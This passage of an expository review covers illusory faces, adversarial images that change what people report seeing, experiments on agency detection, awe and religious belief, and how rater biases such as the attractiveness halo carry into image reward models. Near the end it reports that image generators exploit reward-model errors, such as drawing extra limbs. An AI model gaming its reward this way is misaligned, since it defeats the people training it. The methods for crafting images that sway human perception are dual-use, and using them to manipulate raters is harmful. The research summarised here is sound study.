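The human result for shuffled pictures comes from only 11 people, who said they had never mentally put the pieces back together. Across all participants, shuffling still lowered the average rating from 7.2 to 1.8 out of 10. The cells evidently react to eye-like parts, such as a dark round hole, wherever they are, while people need the whole arrangement of eyes above a mouth to see a face. Human ratings also explained at most about 2% of the variation in a typical face cell's responses to different illusory faces.

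Both accounts may be partly right. Eye-like spots could attract a quick glance, while the overall layout determines whether a person sees a face. This is a conjecture, because the cells were from macaques and the ratings were from people, and nobody knows whether macaques experience the illusion. For a model that learns from human choices, the ratings matter more than the cells. People would probably seldom choose images with scattered eye-like spots but without the right layout.

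### Which random pictures contain the most faces

Most random textures do not look like anything. In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) built two simple mathematical models to predict which kinds would produce the most illusory faces.

One model treats a random picture as a sum of many patterns of light and dark, from broad blobs to fine grain, each with a random strength. A face contains each pattern $i$ at a particular strength $a_i$. In the random picture, the strength varies around zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$, and $\gamma_i$ is how far it can be off before the result stops looking like a face. The likelihood of a match for one pattern is

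$$P(a_i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma_i^2 + \gamma_i^2)}}\; e^{-a_i^2 / 2(\sigma_i^2 + \gamma_i^2)}$$

and the likelihood of the whole face is the product over all the patterns.

Suppose the tolerance $\gamma$ is 1 and a coarse pattern has a strength of 3, since coarse patterns are strong in faces. Including that pattern in the random picture with a standard deviation of 3 makes a match 18 times as likely as leaving it out. A fine pattern might have a strength of only 0.3, and including it with the same standard deviation makes a match only a third as likely. The best random pictures therefore contain coarse patterns and little fine grain. They need enough patterns to form something like an eye, but if there are too many, some will almost certainly spoil the face.

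The other model works with features instead of patterns. A face has four regions, for two eyes, a nose and a mouth. Each must contain exactly one feature of the right kind and none of the other three kinds. If each kind of feature turns up at random $\lambda$ times per region on average, the chance of getting one region right is $\lambda e^{-\lambda} \times e^{-3\lambda}$, and the chance of a complete face is

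$$P = \lambda^4 e^{-16\lambda}$$

The chance is highest, about 1 in 14,000, at $\lambda = 1/4$, when regions contain one feature on average, counting all kinds. It falls to about 1 in 360,000 when features are five times rarer, and to about 1 in 9 million when they are four times more common.

Hamilton and colleagues tested the shared prediction of a peak on 14 people. Each person looked at 90 noise pictures three times each and reported seeing zero to nine faces, including animal faces, each time. They had no time limit and were told there were no correct answers. A filter that removes fine patterns gave the pictures nine levels of detail. Counts peaked at a filter width of 16, which lets through patterns that repeat up to roughly 16 times across the picture. Every participant's count peaked at or near that width, including that of one person who reported trouble recognising faces.

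The number of faces people reported depends heavily on such permissive instructions, but the peak is harder to attribute to them. The pictures came in random order, so a lenient criterion should have raised the counts at every level of detail. People also hadn't given up on the finest noise, because they still spent a long time looking at it. Two groups of seven saw different random pictures, and their results did not differ significantly. However, the experiment tested only filtered noise, and image generators do not produce pictures that way. It suggests that accidental faces are most likely in places such as soft, blotchy textures, but it does not show how often a generator would produce one.

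### Whether vision models see the same faces

Hamilton and colleagues also collected 5,000 photographs of illusory faces from the web, using searches such as "accidental faces". One annotator marked and described each face, and judged about half of them to be accidental rather than designed. The team then tested software that finds human faces in photographs. On a standard detection score from 0 to 100%, a small version scored 9.8% on the illusory faces and a larger one 3.6%. Extra training on animal faces raised the scores to 16.7% and 15.4%, while training on illusory faces raised them more, to 33.9% and 27.1%. Part of the human illusion may therefore come from a need to recognise animals as well as people, which fits Göbel and colleagues' long lists of animals.

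Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, used the same photographs to test six more general vision models. They asked each model to label a face-like region as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. The annotations described most of these faces as something other than human. The table covers 400 of those and shows how often each model answered "human" for the face-like region and for three controls without faces from the same photograph.

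| Model | Face-like region | Region with its tiles shuffled | Another part of the photo | Plain patch of the average colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59% | 25% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51% | 59% | 52% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CLIP, large version | 44% | 87% | 51% | 87% |
| CLIP, small version | 19% | 86% | 28% | 31% |
| ViT | 5% | 9% | 9% | 0.5% |

Only LLaVA-1.5 and SmolVLM answered "human" more often for the face-like region than for any control. Qwen2-VL gave that answer for every plain patch of colour, and when Chen and colleagues asked it to describe 20 such patches, it described a person in all of them. Without the controls, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5 would seem to share the illusion to a similar degree.

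The answers also depended on how the question was worded. The table shows results for the wording that defined "human" as "a human face". When the team listed only the category names, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 11% of the face-like regions and 17% of the other parts of the photos. When they added that the picture might contain a face-like pattern, and widened the human and animal categories to include such patterns, it answered "human" for 96% of the face-like regions and all of the plain patches. Liu and colleagues' participants also reported more faces when they expected them, but people would not see a person in a plain beige patch.

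All six models are small and far behind the best of 2026, so newer ones may do better. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a vision model detects what people see. A reward model for images could learn to favor illusory faces only if its underlying network could distinguish a face-like cloud from an ordinary one.

### Supernormal stimuli

In the mid-twentieth century, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen described birds that preferred crude, exaggerated models to the real thing. An oystercatcher would try to sit on a giant model egg and neglect its own. The model egg is a supernormal stimulus, an artificial object that triggers a response more strongly than the natural object the response evolved for. The bird behaves as if bigger eggs were always better, which does no harm as long as no real egg is that big. This resembles extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy that works over the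 normal range fails at extreme values.

Biologists had to find supernormal stimuli by making physical models and testing them on animals. With a neural network, much of the search can be automated. The network's response depends on the brightness of every pixel, so software can calculate which small changes would strengthen the response, make them, and repeat. Tiny changes to an ordinary photograph often produce an adversarial image, which looks unchanged to people but which the network misclassifies. Whether the same method works on people is a separate question, because nobody can calculate these changes directly for a human brain.

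### Pictures that change what people report

Early results suggested that images built to drive human vision barely work. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial images made for neural networks could sway how people classified them, but only under strict time limits. People saw the pictures so briefly that they classified even the unaltered ones correctly only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

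Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, gave people more time and allowed larger changes. They altered human faces to look like monkey faces, monkey faces to look like human faces, and noise to look like human faces. The typical (root mean square) change per pixel ranged from 14 brightness levels, which was barely perceptible, to 28, which was easy to see, on a scale from 0 to 255. Replacing a human face with the most similar of 250 monkey faces would take a typical change of about 53 levels. People saw each picture for at least a second and had up to four seconds to answer.

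The table shows the results for the most effective method in each direction.

| Alteration | Chose the new category at the largest change | Typical change needed to sway half the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 64% | 27 levels |
| Monkey face to human face | 77% | 23 levels |
| Noise to human face | 94% | about 8 levels (extrapolated) |

The method that worked best for turning human faces into monkey faces used a model of a monkey's brain. Yuan and colleagues recorded how 22 face cells in one monkey responded to about 1,000 pictures and fitted a neural network to predict those responses. The model was rough, explaining about 40% of the variation in responses to new pictures. They then adjusted human faces until the predicted responses resembled those to monkey faces, and this changed what people reported seeing.

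In the other two directions, the much simpler method of blending in a picture from the target category worked best. The 94% for noise is also less surprising because the altered noise contained a faint real face, which people who said "face" were partly detecting. The type of change still mattered, since turning the same alteration upside down reduced the success rate to 18%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that pareidolia helped, and so did the question, which told people to look for faces.

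When monkeys saw the altered pictures for a tenth of a second, their face cells showed a broadly similar pattern. At the largest change, the best method made the cells respond to 21% of human faces as if they were monkey faces, and to 91% of noise images as if they were faces. Changes designed for ordinary vision networks hardly affected monkeys or people. The networks were far easier to fool. When the starting picture was a face, changes of only one or two brightness levels fooled them half the time.

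The kind of network used in the search therefore matters. In *Strong and precise modulation of human percepts via robustified ANNs*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used "robustified" networks, which are trained to resist adversarial changes. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the finding that small changes made with standard networks did not affect people, but those made with robustified networks strongly disrupted what people saw. A likely reason is that a robustified network cannot rely on faint textures that people ignore, so changing its answer requires changing things that people also notice.

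Wei and colleagues used an image generator to make handwritten digits that one network would classify as, say, a 3 and another as a 7. Because the images were new rather than altered, there is no size of change to report. After excluding inattentive participants, they had answers from 246 people on nearly 20,000 digits. For about 80% of the digits, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended numbers. But often nearly everyone chose the same one of the two, so those digits were less ambiguous to people than to the networks.

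They then tried to exploit differences between individuals. Eighteen people each labelled 500 digits, and the team adjusted a network to match each person. For every pair of people, they generated about 180 digits meant to look like one number to one person and a different number to the other. The pair split between the two intended numbers about 3 percentage points more often than with the original digits. When they did split, each person chose the number intended for them about 12 points more often. The 3-point effect is very small, but the 12-point effect suggests that a few hundred answers are enough to learn something useful about how one person sees. Exploiting biases that people share doesn't require this personal data.

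### A pattern for a predicted brain

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, used a model instead of people to search for a picture that would activate the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds more to faces than to other objects. The model, Meta's TRIBE v2, predicts the response to a film at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain, as measured by a scanner that tracks blood oxygen. They adjusted a grey picture over 3,000 steps to raise the predicted response in the face area and lower it elsewhere.

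All five attempts produced eyes, noses or jaws, although no step in the procedure specified a face. The best picture had a predicted response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a real face. The predicted response was 0.039 for a line drawing of a face and −0.020 for random noise.

These numbers are a model's predictions, not brain recordings. Bladon and Bent never showed the pictures to anyone, and they compared them with only one photograph. TRIBE v2 learned from films, so its predictions may be less accurate for one still picture repeated 64 times, the input used here. Searches like this also tend to find the model's errors as well as the brain's real preferences. A colour version had almost the same predicted response as the grey one, 0.343, but it had a fine pink and green texture over the face, which Bladon and Bent consider a quirk of the model. The picture with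 the highest predicted response was not clearly the most face-like. The result is a good reason to test this in a brain scanner, but it is not yet evidence of a supernormal stimulus for people.

### Art as a search for strong responses

People may have been running such searches by hand for thousands of years. *Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019) proposes that artists make pictures and sculptures by optimising their effect on the human visual system. On this view, anyone who can recognise objects, try things out and judge the results could invent art, without a special instinct or a learned code of symbols.

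Evans's main evidence comes from networks that learned to recognise objects in photographs and had seen almost no art. Software can adjust a picture to excite a chosen part of such a network, and the results include caricature-like animals, hybrid creatures and ornamental patterns. Software can also redraw a photograph in the style of a woodcut or a crayon drawing so that the network still responds to what the photograph depicts. Evans compares the pictures that most excite the network to the supernormal stimuli of animal research. He also cites a 1960s study in which two professors kept their son away from nearly all pictures until he was 19 months old, and the boy then recognised line drawings at once.

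Painters cannot calculate how to improve millions of pixels at a time, but Evans argues that they make up for it with intelligence and by building on each other's work. Medieval painters, for instance, made small changes to earlier Madonnas, so a line of artists could carry out a search that would be too slow for one. This resembles engagement selection, with viewers' judgment in place of likes.

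Much of the proposal is untested. Evans acknowledges that photographs are already partly art, because people compose them for others to look at. A fairer test would train a network on shaky, two-eyed video, similar to what a person sees while walking. It is also unclear whether artists can sense how strongly a picture excites the visual system, or only judge related qualities, such as how typical a face looks. The networks also had no training on emotion, which much art is meant to convey.

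The largest gap in this evidence is about what people like. Evans notes that neuroscientists cannot yet fully explain why exciting the visual system should give pleasure. The experiments on illusory faces and altered pictures do not help, because they asked people to count, sort, find or look, and never to say which picture they preferred. Looking quickly at a face-like potato does not show that a person likes it. The closest thing to a measure of approval is in Hamilton and colleagues' dataset, where the one annotator recorded whether each illusory face was amusing. The searches show that software with a reasonable model of human vision can find pictures that change what people see, but preference data would be needed to show whether people would also choose those pictures. Some of them might well repel people, as a human face halfway to a monkey's probably would.

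## Experiments on agency detection, awe and religious belief

Experiments give little support to some scholars' view that the tendency to see faces in clouds helps explain why people believe in gods. If it did, religious imagery might appeal to people for much the same reason that illusory faces do, and almost any group of raters would share the bias. Religious belief seems to depend more on what people saw their parents and neighbours do, so a religious image should affect some audiences strongly and others hardly at all.

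### Predators and false alarms

The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that when our ancestors heard a rustle, mistaking a predator for the wind was far more dangerous than mistaking the wind for a predator. Natural selection should therefore have favoured people who detected too many agents (beings with intentions) over people who detected too few. The psychologist Justin Barrett named the proposed mechanism the "hyperactive agent-detection device". McKay and Whitehouse (2014), in *Religion and Morality*, explain that some versions of the theory cover only perception, such as seeing a figure in the dark, while broader versions include the feeling that someone must have caused an event that has no obvious cause.

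On this theory, belief in gods is a by-product of agency detection. People keep sensing agents they cannot find, and an invisible agent would account for the experience. McKay and Whitehouse add that gods may be supernormal stimuli for agency detection. They compare gods to high-heeled shoes, which exaggerate features of a woman's walk.

The argument about the harm from each mistake is easy to check with invented numbers. Suppose a forager hears 1,000 rustles, and predators cause 50 of them. Fleeing from the wind wastes 1 unit of effort, and ignoring a predator is 100 times as bad. The forager's sensitivity (d′) is 1, so the sounds are hard to tell apart.

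| Forager's rule | Predators missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral criterion (c = 0) | 15 | 293 | 1,793 |
| Best criterion (c = −1.66) | 1 | 833 | 933 |
| Flee every time | 0 | 950 | 950 |

The best criterion comes from a standard formula:

$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{harmless rustles}}{\text{predators}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right)$$

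In this case, the value is the logarithm of 19 × 0.01, or −1.66. A forager who follows this rule flees on seven out of eight occasions when there is only wind, yet has about half the average loss of one with a neutral criterion.

The result depends on both how common and how dangerous predators are. If predators caused only one rustle in 1,000, the best criterion would be +2.3, and the forager should ignore nearly every rustle, even though a miss would still be 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. The calculation shows only that fleeing can be the better choice. Someone can run from a noise without believing that an animal made it, let alone believing in a god.

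### More noise, more misses

If poor viewing conditions reduce the forager's sensitivity from 1 to 0.5, the best criterion under the same formula drops from −1.66 to −3.3. People with a built-in bias of this kind should therefore be more willing to report an agent when they can barely see.

Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, tested this with 74 people in Poland. Each person watched 160 two-second clips of white dots moving on a black screen. In half the clips, 12 of the dots moved like the joints of a person walking, which people normally recognise at once. In the other half, the same 12 dots were scattered across the screen. Between 24 and 192 extra moving dots made the walker harder to find. The team told one group that 75% of the clips contained a walker and the other that 25% did.

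Extra dots made people in both groups more likely to answer "no". They missed more walkers instead of imagining more, the opposite of what a hyperactive detector should do. Scores on a questionnaire about paranormal and supernatural beliefs did not predict people's criterion. A more complex analysis gave some evidence that belief mattered in combination with noise and expectations, but Szymanek and colleagues found no significant effect when they looked separately at the two noisiest conditions.

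A defender of the theory could reply that missing a walker made of dots on a screen did participants no harm, so they had no reason to report one on weak evidence. That is a fair point, but it narrows the theory to the claim that people over-detect agents when they feel threatened, rather than whenever the evidence is unclear.

The group that had been led to expect many walkers had a more lenient criterion, by 0.27 with the fewest extra dots and by 0.53 with the most. This fits a rival theory by Marc Andersen, in which the brain combines what it expects with what it senses, and relies more on expectation when the senses are unreliable. Under this theory, a visitor who enters a chapel at dusk is likely to sense a presence only if their culture has taught them to expect one, for example through stories that the chapel is haunted.

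It is less clear that the participants actually saw more walkers. When the dots became unreadable, participants may have answered according to the odds they were given, which is a sensible way to guess. Szymanek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a group that knows the true odds of 50%. Expectations had no detectable effect on the 26 people who guessed the study's purpose before the halfway point, perhaps because they no longer trusted the odds.

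### Do believers see more agents?

If over-detecting agents leads to belief in the supernatural, believers should over-detect them more than sceptics do. In 2013, the psychologist Michiel van Elk reported that believers in the paranormal more often saw a walking figure where there was none. According to McKay and Whitehouse, his data showed no such difference for traditional religious belief.

Believers might just say "yes" more often, whatever the question. To check, van Elk (2015), in *Perceptual Biases in Relation to Paranormal and Conspiracy Beliefs*, asked 55 visitors at two Dutch paranormal fairs whether each of 240 noisy pictures showed a face or a house. Neither answer is a "yes", so a general tendency to say "yes" would not favor either one. If believers over-detect agents in particular, they should mistake houses for faces.

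The more sceptical half of the visitors were biased towards seeing houses and often mistook faces for them, while believers leaned towards neither answer. The difference between the groups was clear only for the noisiest pictures, and the halls were distracting. The groups also differed in education, but belief still predicted accuracy on the noisiest faces after van Elk controlled for education, age and gender. He concludes that his earlier result may have come from a general readiness to say "yes".

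The largest of these experiments, reported in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception* (Müller and Hartmann, 2023), did find a more lenient criterion among believers. Psychology students in Bern recruited acquaintances and relatives, and the analysis included 723 of them. Half looked for faces in noisy pictures and half looked for houses. Everyone judged 100 pictures, half of which contained the target, and then another 100 after being told, correctly, that either a quarter or three quarters of these would contain it.

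People with stronger beliefs in paranormal phenomena, such as ghosts and telepathy, made slightly more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in belief raised the odds of a false alarm by about 10%, which would take someone who saw a target in 22% of the pure-noise pictures to just under 24%. The same increase shifted the criterion by 0.035. Expectations about the task mattered far more, as the average criterion differed by 0.28 between people who expected a quarter of the pictures to contain a target and people who expected three quarters.

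Müller and Hartmann found no sign that the link with belief was stronger for faces than for houses. Houses are not agents, so the difference between believers and sceptics does not seem to be specific to agents. It may be more than a habit of saying "yes", because that habit would also make believers miss fewer real targets, and they did not miss significantly fewer. Believers were also more confident than sceptics when they reported a pattern in pure noise, but not when the picture contained a target.

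The questionnaire covered beliefs such as mind-reading and past lives, which many devout people reject. Studies of religious belief itself have had mixed results. Riekki and colleagues reported in 2013 that religious people more readily saw face-like images in photographs of furniture, buildings and landscapes. But Ara Norenzayan and colleagues found that people who tended to see human qualities in nature were more likely to believe in the paranormal and, at least among Christians, no more likely to believe in God. This tendency was supposed to produce religious belief, but McKay and Whitehouse suggest that Christians may suppress such thoughts because they resemble idolatry.

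The small positive results in this field may also be unreliable. *Paranormal beliefs and cognitive function* (Dean, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 71 studies with nearly 21,000 participants. The studies reported an average of 43 significance tests each, which would produce about two false positives per study even if belief were related to nothing. Only 12 studies corrected for this, and only two registered their plans in advance. Dean and colleagues still rated three quarters of the studies as good or strong overall, and found that quality had improved over time.

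Even a reliable correlation between religious belief and false alarms in detecting agents would not show which came first. Someone who grows up with stories about spirits has practice in looking for them, so belief could cause the false alarms as easily as result from them. As of 2014, McKay and Whitehouse knew of no published experiment that had tested whether showing people signs of an agent makes them more religious.

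### Awe in the laboratory

Awe might also encourage religious belief in another way. The psychologists Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham proposed that people feel uncertain when they encounter something vast and hard to comprehend, and deal with the uncertainty by looking for an agent behind what they encountered. In 2014 they published five experiments with 76 to 120 people each. In the first, people who had watched sweeping views of nature expressed more belief that God or other supernatural forces control events than people who had watched funny animals or an interview. Valdesolo and Graham also reported that awe increased agency detection, which they measured by asking people whether a person or a computer had produced strings of random digits.

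These results have not held up well. Graziosi, Chirico and colleagues (2026) set out to study how awe produces its effects, but could not reproduce the effects. *A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects* reports their six experiments, which involved just over 2,000 people. The first three combined methods in new ways, and the other three closely copied earlier experiments, with about 2.5 times as many participants as the originals.

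The table shows how much awe people reported. The scales differed, so the numbers are comparable within a row but not always between rows.

| Study | People | Source of awe | Awe group | Control groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | Video of Yosemite National Park | 7.7 | 5.0 (funny animals), 4.3 (interview) |
| 2 | 570 | Writing about an experience of nature | 7.0 | 6.0 (happy memory), 4.0 (morning routine) |
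| 3 | 91 | Floating up from a building into space in virtual reality | 7.5 | 7.2 (same journey in reverse), 5.5 (white living room) |
| 4 | 300 | Valdesolo and Graham's nature video | 5.6 | 3.0 (funny animals), 4.3 (interview) |
| 5 | 188 | Writing about a natural scene | 5.8 | 4.1 (proud memory), 2.8 (ordinary event) |
| 6 | 263 | Reading about climbing the Eiffel Tower | 2.8 | 2.5 (unnamed tower) |

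Awe rose in every study except the last, but it had almost no other effect. In Study 1, average supernatural belief on a ten-point scale was 4.75 after the awe video, 4.69 after the animal video and 4.60 after the interview. All three groups gave nearly the same answers about the random digits. The awe group did not report being more helpful than the others, and it was no more inclined to see minds in things such as trees and robots. It reported slightly more satisfaction with life than the interview group, but not more than the animal group.

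In Study 2, supernatural belief was marginally lower in the awe group than in either control group. In Study 3, run in a laboratory, a research assistant dropped pens to see how many the participant would pick up. Again, neither belief nor behaviour differed significantly between the groups. But the study was small, and the reverse journey, used as a control, produced almost as much awe as the main one, so only the white living room was a useful comparison.

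Another weakness of the first three studies is that participants answered a long series of questionnaires in a fixed order, so their awe could have faded before they reached the relevant ones. Graziosi and colleagues therefore designed Study 4 to closely replicate Valdesolo and Graham's first experiment, using the same videos and questions but running it online.

| Study 4 | Nature video | Funny animals | Interview |
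|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in supernatural control | 4.75 | 4.39 | 3.99 |
| Belief in God | 5.36 | 4.68 | 4.64 |

Neither row shows a significant difference overall. The nature video produced more belief in supernatural control than the interview did (p = 0.028), but not more than the animals did. The difference from the interview is weak evidence that awe increases this belief, because the interview group felt more awe than the animal group but scored lower on belief.

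A small effect is still possible. All the averages differ in the predicted direction, and the true difference in supernatural control between the nature and animal groups could plausibly be anything from a slight drop to a rise of one point. But Graziosi and one of her co-authors had already repeated the experiment in person with Valdesolo, using about 300 people and a plan registered in advance. They found no effect on supernatural control, even compared with the interview alone.

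Studies 5 and 6 tested other claims about awe. In Study 5, people who had written about a natural scene were no more ethical than the control groups in their answers to dilemmas such as whether to keep too much change from a café. They agreed more strongly with the statement "I felt the presence of something greater than myself", at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.0 after an ordinary memory and 3.2 after a proud one. Agreement need not be religious, since a mountain is also greater than oneself, and Graziosi and colleagues regard the feeling as arguably a part of awe and not a consequence of it. Study 6 could not test the effects of awe, because the story about the Eiffel Tower did not produce significantly more of it than the other story. The two groups also did not differ in satisfaction with life, in how much time they felt they had or in whether they preferred experiences to possessions.

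Graziosi and colleagues suggest that videos and writing tasks may provide only "micro" doses of awe, and that a religious ritual or a psychedelic drug might do more. People who reported more awe in their studies tended to score higher on several outcomes, but this could be because people who already hold such beliefs are more easily moved by nature. A person rating a picture or a paragraph also gets a small dose, so weak awe is the relevant kind for approval signals. No one in the experiments rated the quality of a text or an image, so they don't show whether awe makes people approve of something more.

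*Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* (Van Elk, 2022) reviews other quick ways of changing religious belief that also failed when researchers repeated them. An early experiment suggested that prompting people to think analytically makes them less religious, but a larger study did not reproduce the result. Van Elk's own team found no evidence that making people feel they lack control strengthens their belief in a controlling God.

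### Memorable but hard to believe

Another theory concerns the content of religious ideas. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer argued that people are especially likely to remember and repeat "minimally counterintuitive" ideas, which break one or two basic expectations about their category and keep the rest. People expect a statue to be solid, to stay where it is and to have no thoughts. A statue that hears prayers breaks only the last of these expectations, so the idea is surprising, but listeners can still work out where to find the statue and what they might ask of it. An idea that breaks many expectations is too confusing to pass on.

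*Memory and Belief in the Transmission of Counterintuitive Content* (Willard, Henrich and Norenzayan, 2016) describes a study in which Boyer and Charles Ramble found that people remembered more of a story's counterintuitive items than its ordinary ones. It also describes an analysis of the Grimms' fairy tales, which found that the best-known ones tend to contain two or three counterintuitive elements. But the memory advantage disappears when people expect strange content, as they do in science fiction, so it could also disappear for a believer who has known since childhood about a statue that listens.

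A bigger problem is that people can remember an idea without believing it. Mickey Mouse is minimally counterintuitive, but nobody worships him. Christians know about Zeus but don't believe in him, even though he is much like a god they could believe in. To measure memory and belief separately, Willard and colleagues ran three experiments with 283 students in total. Participants read a set of stories or items, did mathematics for five minutes, wrote down what they remembered, and then rated how believable everything was on a seven-point scale.

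| Material | Ordinary content recalled | Counterintuitive content recalled | Belief in ordinary content | Belief in counterintuitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folktales | 41% | 36–38% | 3.3 | 1.5–1.6 |
| Exhibits in a museum on another planet | 2.3 of 12 | 3.3 of 12 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Science news | 2.9 of 6 | 3.1 of 6 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

Counterintuitive content had a clear advantage in memory only in the museum story, which came from Boyer and Ramble's work. It had none in the folktales, and for the science news the result depended on the statistical method. Participants found the counterintuitive stories much less believable every time, and this gap did not shrink over a week in the two experiments that checked. In the third experiment, participants could earn a dollar for each story they correctly identified as real, and they bet less on the counterintuitive ones, at 37 cents per story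 compared with 61. They found the invented counterintuitive stories more believable than the real ones, so they were not simply good at spotting fakes.

In the folktale experiment, Willard and colleagues also asked how much people liked each story, which is the closest any of these studies comes to an approval signal. The counterintuitive versions scored 3.8 and 4.0 out of 7 and the ordinary version 3.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. On this evidence, this kind of strangeness does little to raise approval on average. Separately, it might help someone scrolling past remember a picture such as the shrimp-bodied Jesus.

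### Actions that make beliefs credible

People still believe many counterintuitive things, so something other than the content must persuade them. In 2009, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that they look at what other people do. Someone who says a mushroom is safe to eat may be lying for personal gain, but someone who eats it is much more convincing. Henrich called such an act a credibility-enhancing display, an action that someone would be unlikely to take without sincerely holding the belief. Religious examples include fasting, giving money to a church, attending services every week and, at the extreme, martyrdom.

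Willard and colleagues tested this in a fourth experiment with about 70 students. Each participant received five one-dollar coins to bet on which science stories were true. A correct bet doubled the money and a wrong one lost it. An actor posing as another participant argued for either the counterintuitive stories or the ordinary ones, using the same script each time. With some participants he also bet a dollar on each story he had argued for, and with others he bet nothing.

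His words alone had no clear effect. When he also bet on the counterintuitive stories, participants put about $1.30 more on them than when he had only praised them, and they did not bet more on the ordinary ones. When he bet on the ordinary stories, participants bet more only on those. Overall, his bets multiplied the odds that a participant would back the same story by about 6.7, although the sample was small and the true figure could be from 1.8 to 25.

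This is good evidence that a costly act can persuade people to risk money on an idea they would otherwise doubt. But participants may have concluded that the stranger knew something, or copied him without thinking, and either is very different from religious faith. The stories were about science, so the experiment supports the general mechanism more than its application to religion.

The evidence on religious belief itself comes from surveys. Ishii and Watanabe (2024), in *Cultural transmission and religious belief*, used data from 43 countries or regions and published their plan in advance. Their main analysis covered 8,900 people born between 1971 and 1981. Those whose mothers had attended services at least weekly had 1.8 times the odds of believing in God, and those whose fathers had done so had 2.9 times the odds. In a typical country, the model's estimated chance that a man believes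 in God is 57% if neither parent attended weekly, 71% if only his mother did, 79% if only his father did, and 87% if both did.

The wider community also mattered. Ishii and Watanabe calculated the share of older adults in each country who took part every week in religious activities other than services. An increase of one standard deviation in this share doubled the odds that a younger person believed in God. Fathers made less difference in countries where the share was high, perhaps because children there had many other examples to follow. Among people born between 1981 and 1990, the mother's attendance was a stronger predictor than the father's, so fathers do not always have the larger influence.

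These are correlations, and they depend on adults' memories of childhood. Believers may recall their parents as more devout than they were. Parents who attend services every week also talk about religion more, and they pass on genes as well as habits. Jonathan Lanman and Michael Buhrmester addressed part of this problem by controlling for how much the people around the children talked about religion, and found that what parents did still predicted their children's belief.

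Van Elk and his colleagues compared how well parents' religious displays, thinking style, agency detection and mentalising (the ability to work out what others are thinking) predicted supernatural belief in several countries. Parents' displays were by far the strongest predictor. Other research has found a small but fairly reliable link between mentalising and belief, so inborn abilities may also play a part. These abilities may allow people to imagine a god with thoughts and wishes, while upbringing determines whether they believe in one, and in which.

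### Trust in religious authority

Many religious doctrines are too abstract for most believers to have arrived at by intuition or by watching their parents. In *Religious authority and the transmission of abstract god concepts* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Cofnas argues that ordinary believers accept such doctrines because they defer to the superior expertise of religious authorities, a simple explanation that he says cognitive scientists of religion have neglected. A Catholic can sincerely accept the doctrine of the Trinity without being able to explain it, just as most people accept that atoms contain quarks. Both rely on someone who is supposed to understand the subject.

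Van Elk describes an experiment in which his team gave people in many countries profound-sounding statements and attributed them to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. People generally found the statements more profound when they were attributed to the scientist. The gap was widest among atheists, while religious participants tended to find meaning in statements from both sources. Unlike in the other experiments on belief, participants judged the quality of a text, which is closer to what a rater does.

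### Which audiences a piety cue affects

People learn which figures are sacred, and the surveys suggest that they also largely learn whether to care about them. A picture of a saint can trigger reverence only in someone who has learned both, but people can see an illusory face without this learning. In Hamilton and colleagues' experiment with filtered noise, all participants saw faces most often at or near the same level of detail. Müller and Hartmann had to discard two of their pure-noise pictures because so many people reported a target in them, and on inspection both seemed to contain facial features by accident.

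This difference affects how far training could amplify each kind of cue. Suppose devout raters choose a picture with a saint over an equally good picture without one 73% of the time, the same rate as for the faces in clouds earlier. Suppose also that other raters are indifferent. The base model puts a saint in 10% of its pictures, and developers train it at β = 3 on the pooled choices.

| Raters | Choices won by the saint | Bonus in the reward model | Pictures with a saint after training |
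|---|---|---|---|
| All devout | 73% | 1.0 | 69% |
| 80% devout | 68% | 0.8 | 53% |
| 20% devout | 55% | 0.2 | 16% |
| 20% devout, and the others choose the saint only 45% of the time | 51% | 0.02 | 11% |

If people like illusory faces at all, a face would be close to the first row with almost any group of raters, because nearly everyone can see it. A saint could do as well only if nearly all the raters were devout, for instance if they came from one religious community. With a mixed group, the reward model could barely reflect even a strong response among believers.

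## Tests of image models trained on human preferences

The earlier examples of clouds and saints are invented, but researchers have traced a real bias from people's judgments, through reward models, to generated pictures. People tend to rank a picture of a face as better quality when they find the face attractive. Several reward models give such pictures higher scores, and generators that optimise those scores produce more attractive faces, even when the prompt asks for the opposite. Image models also learn to draw things people dislike, such as extra limbs, by exploiting errors in the reward model rather than human perception.

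### Ranking faces by quality

The attractiveness halo effect is the tendency to credit good-looking people with unrelated virtues such as kindness or competence. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether the effect extends to how people judge the quality of a picture. They recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces from best to worst. The team told participants that AI had generated every face, but two of the four in each set were real photographs. Afterwards, participants rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

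A generated face can be both unattractive and badly drawn, so a low rank could reflect either. The team therefore compared only the two real photographs in each set, which could not contain a generator's mistakes. Participants tended to rank the photograph they found more attractive higher, whether they were told to rank by "image fidelity/quality" (p = 0.0018) or by "aesthetic preference" (p = 0.0006), though the tendency was stronger in the second group (p = 0.028). Faces that looked more trustworthy also tended to rank higher, though the evidence for this was weaker, and familiarity made no significant difference.

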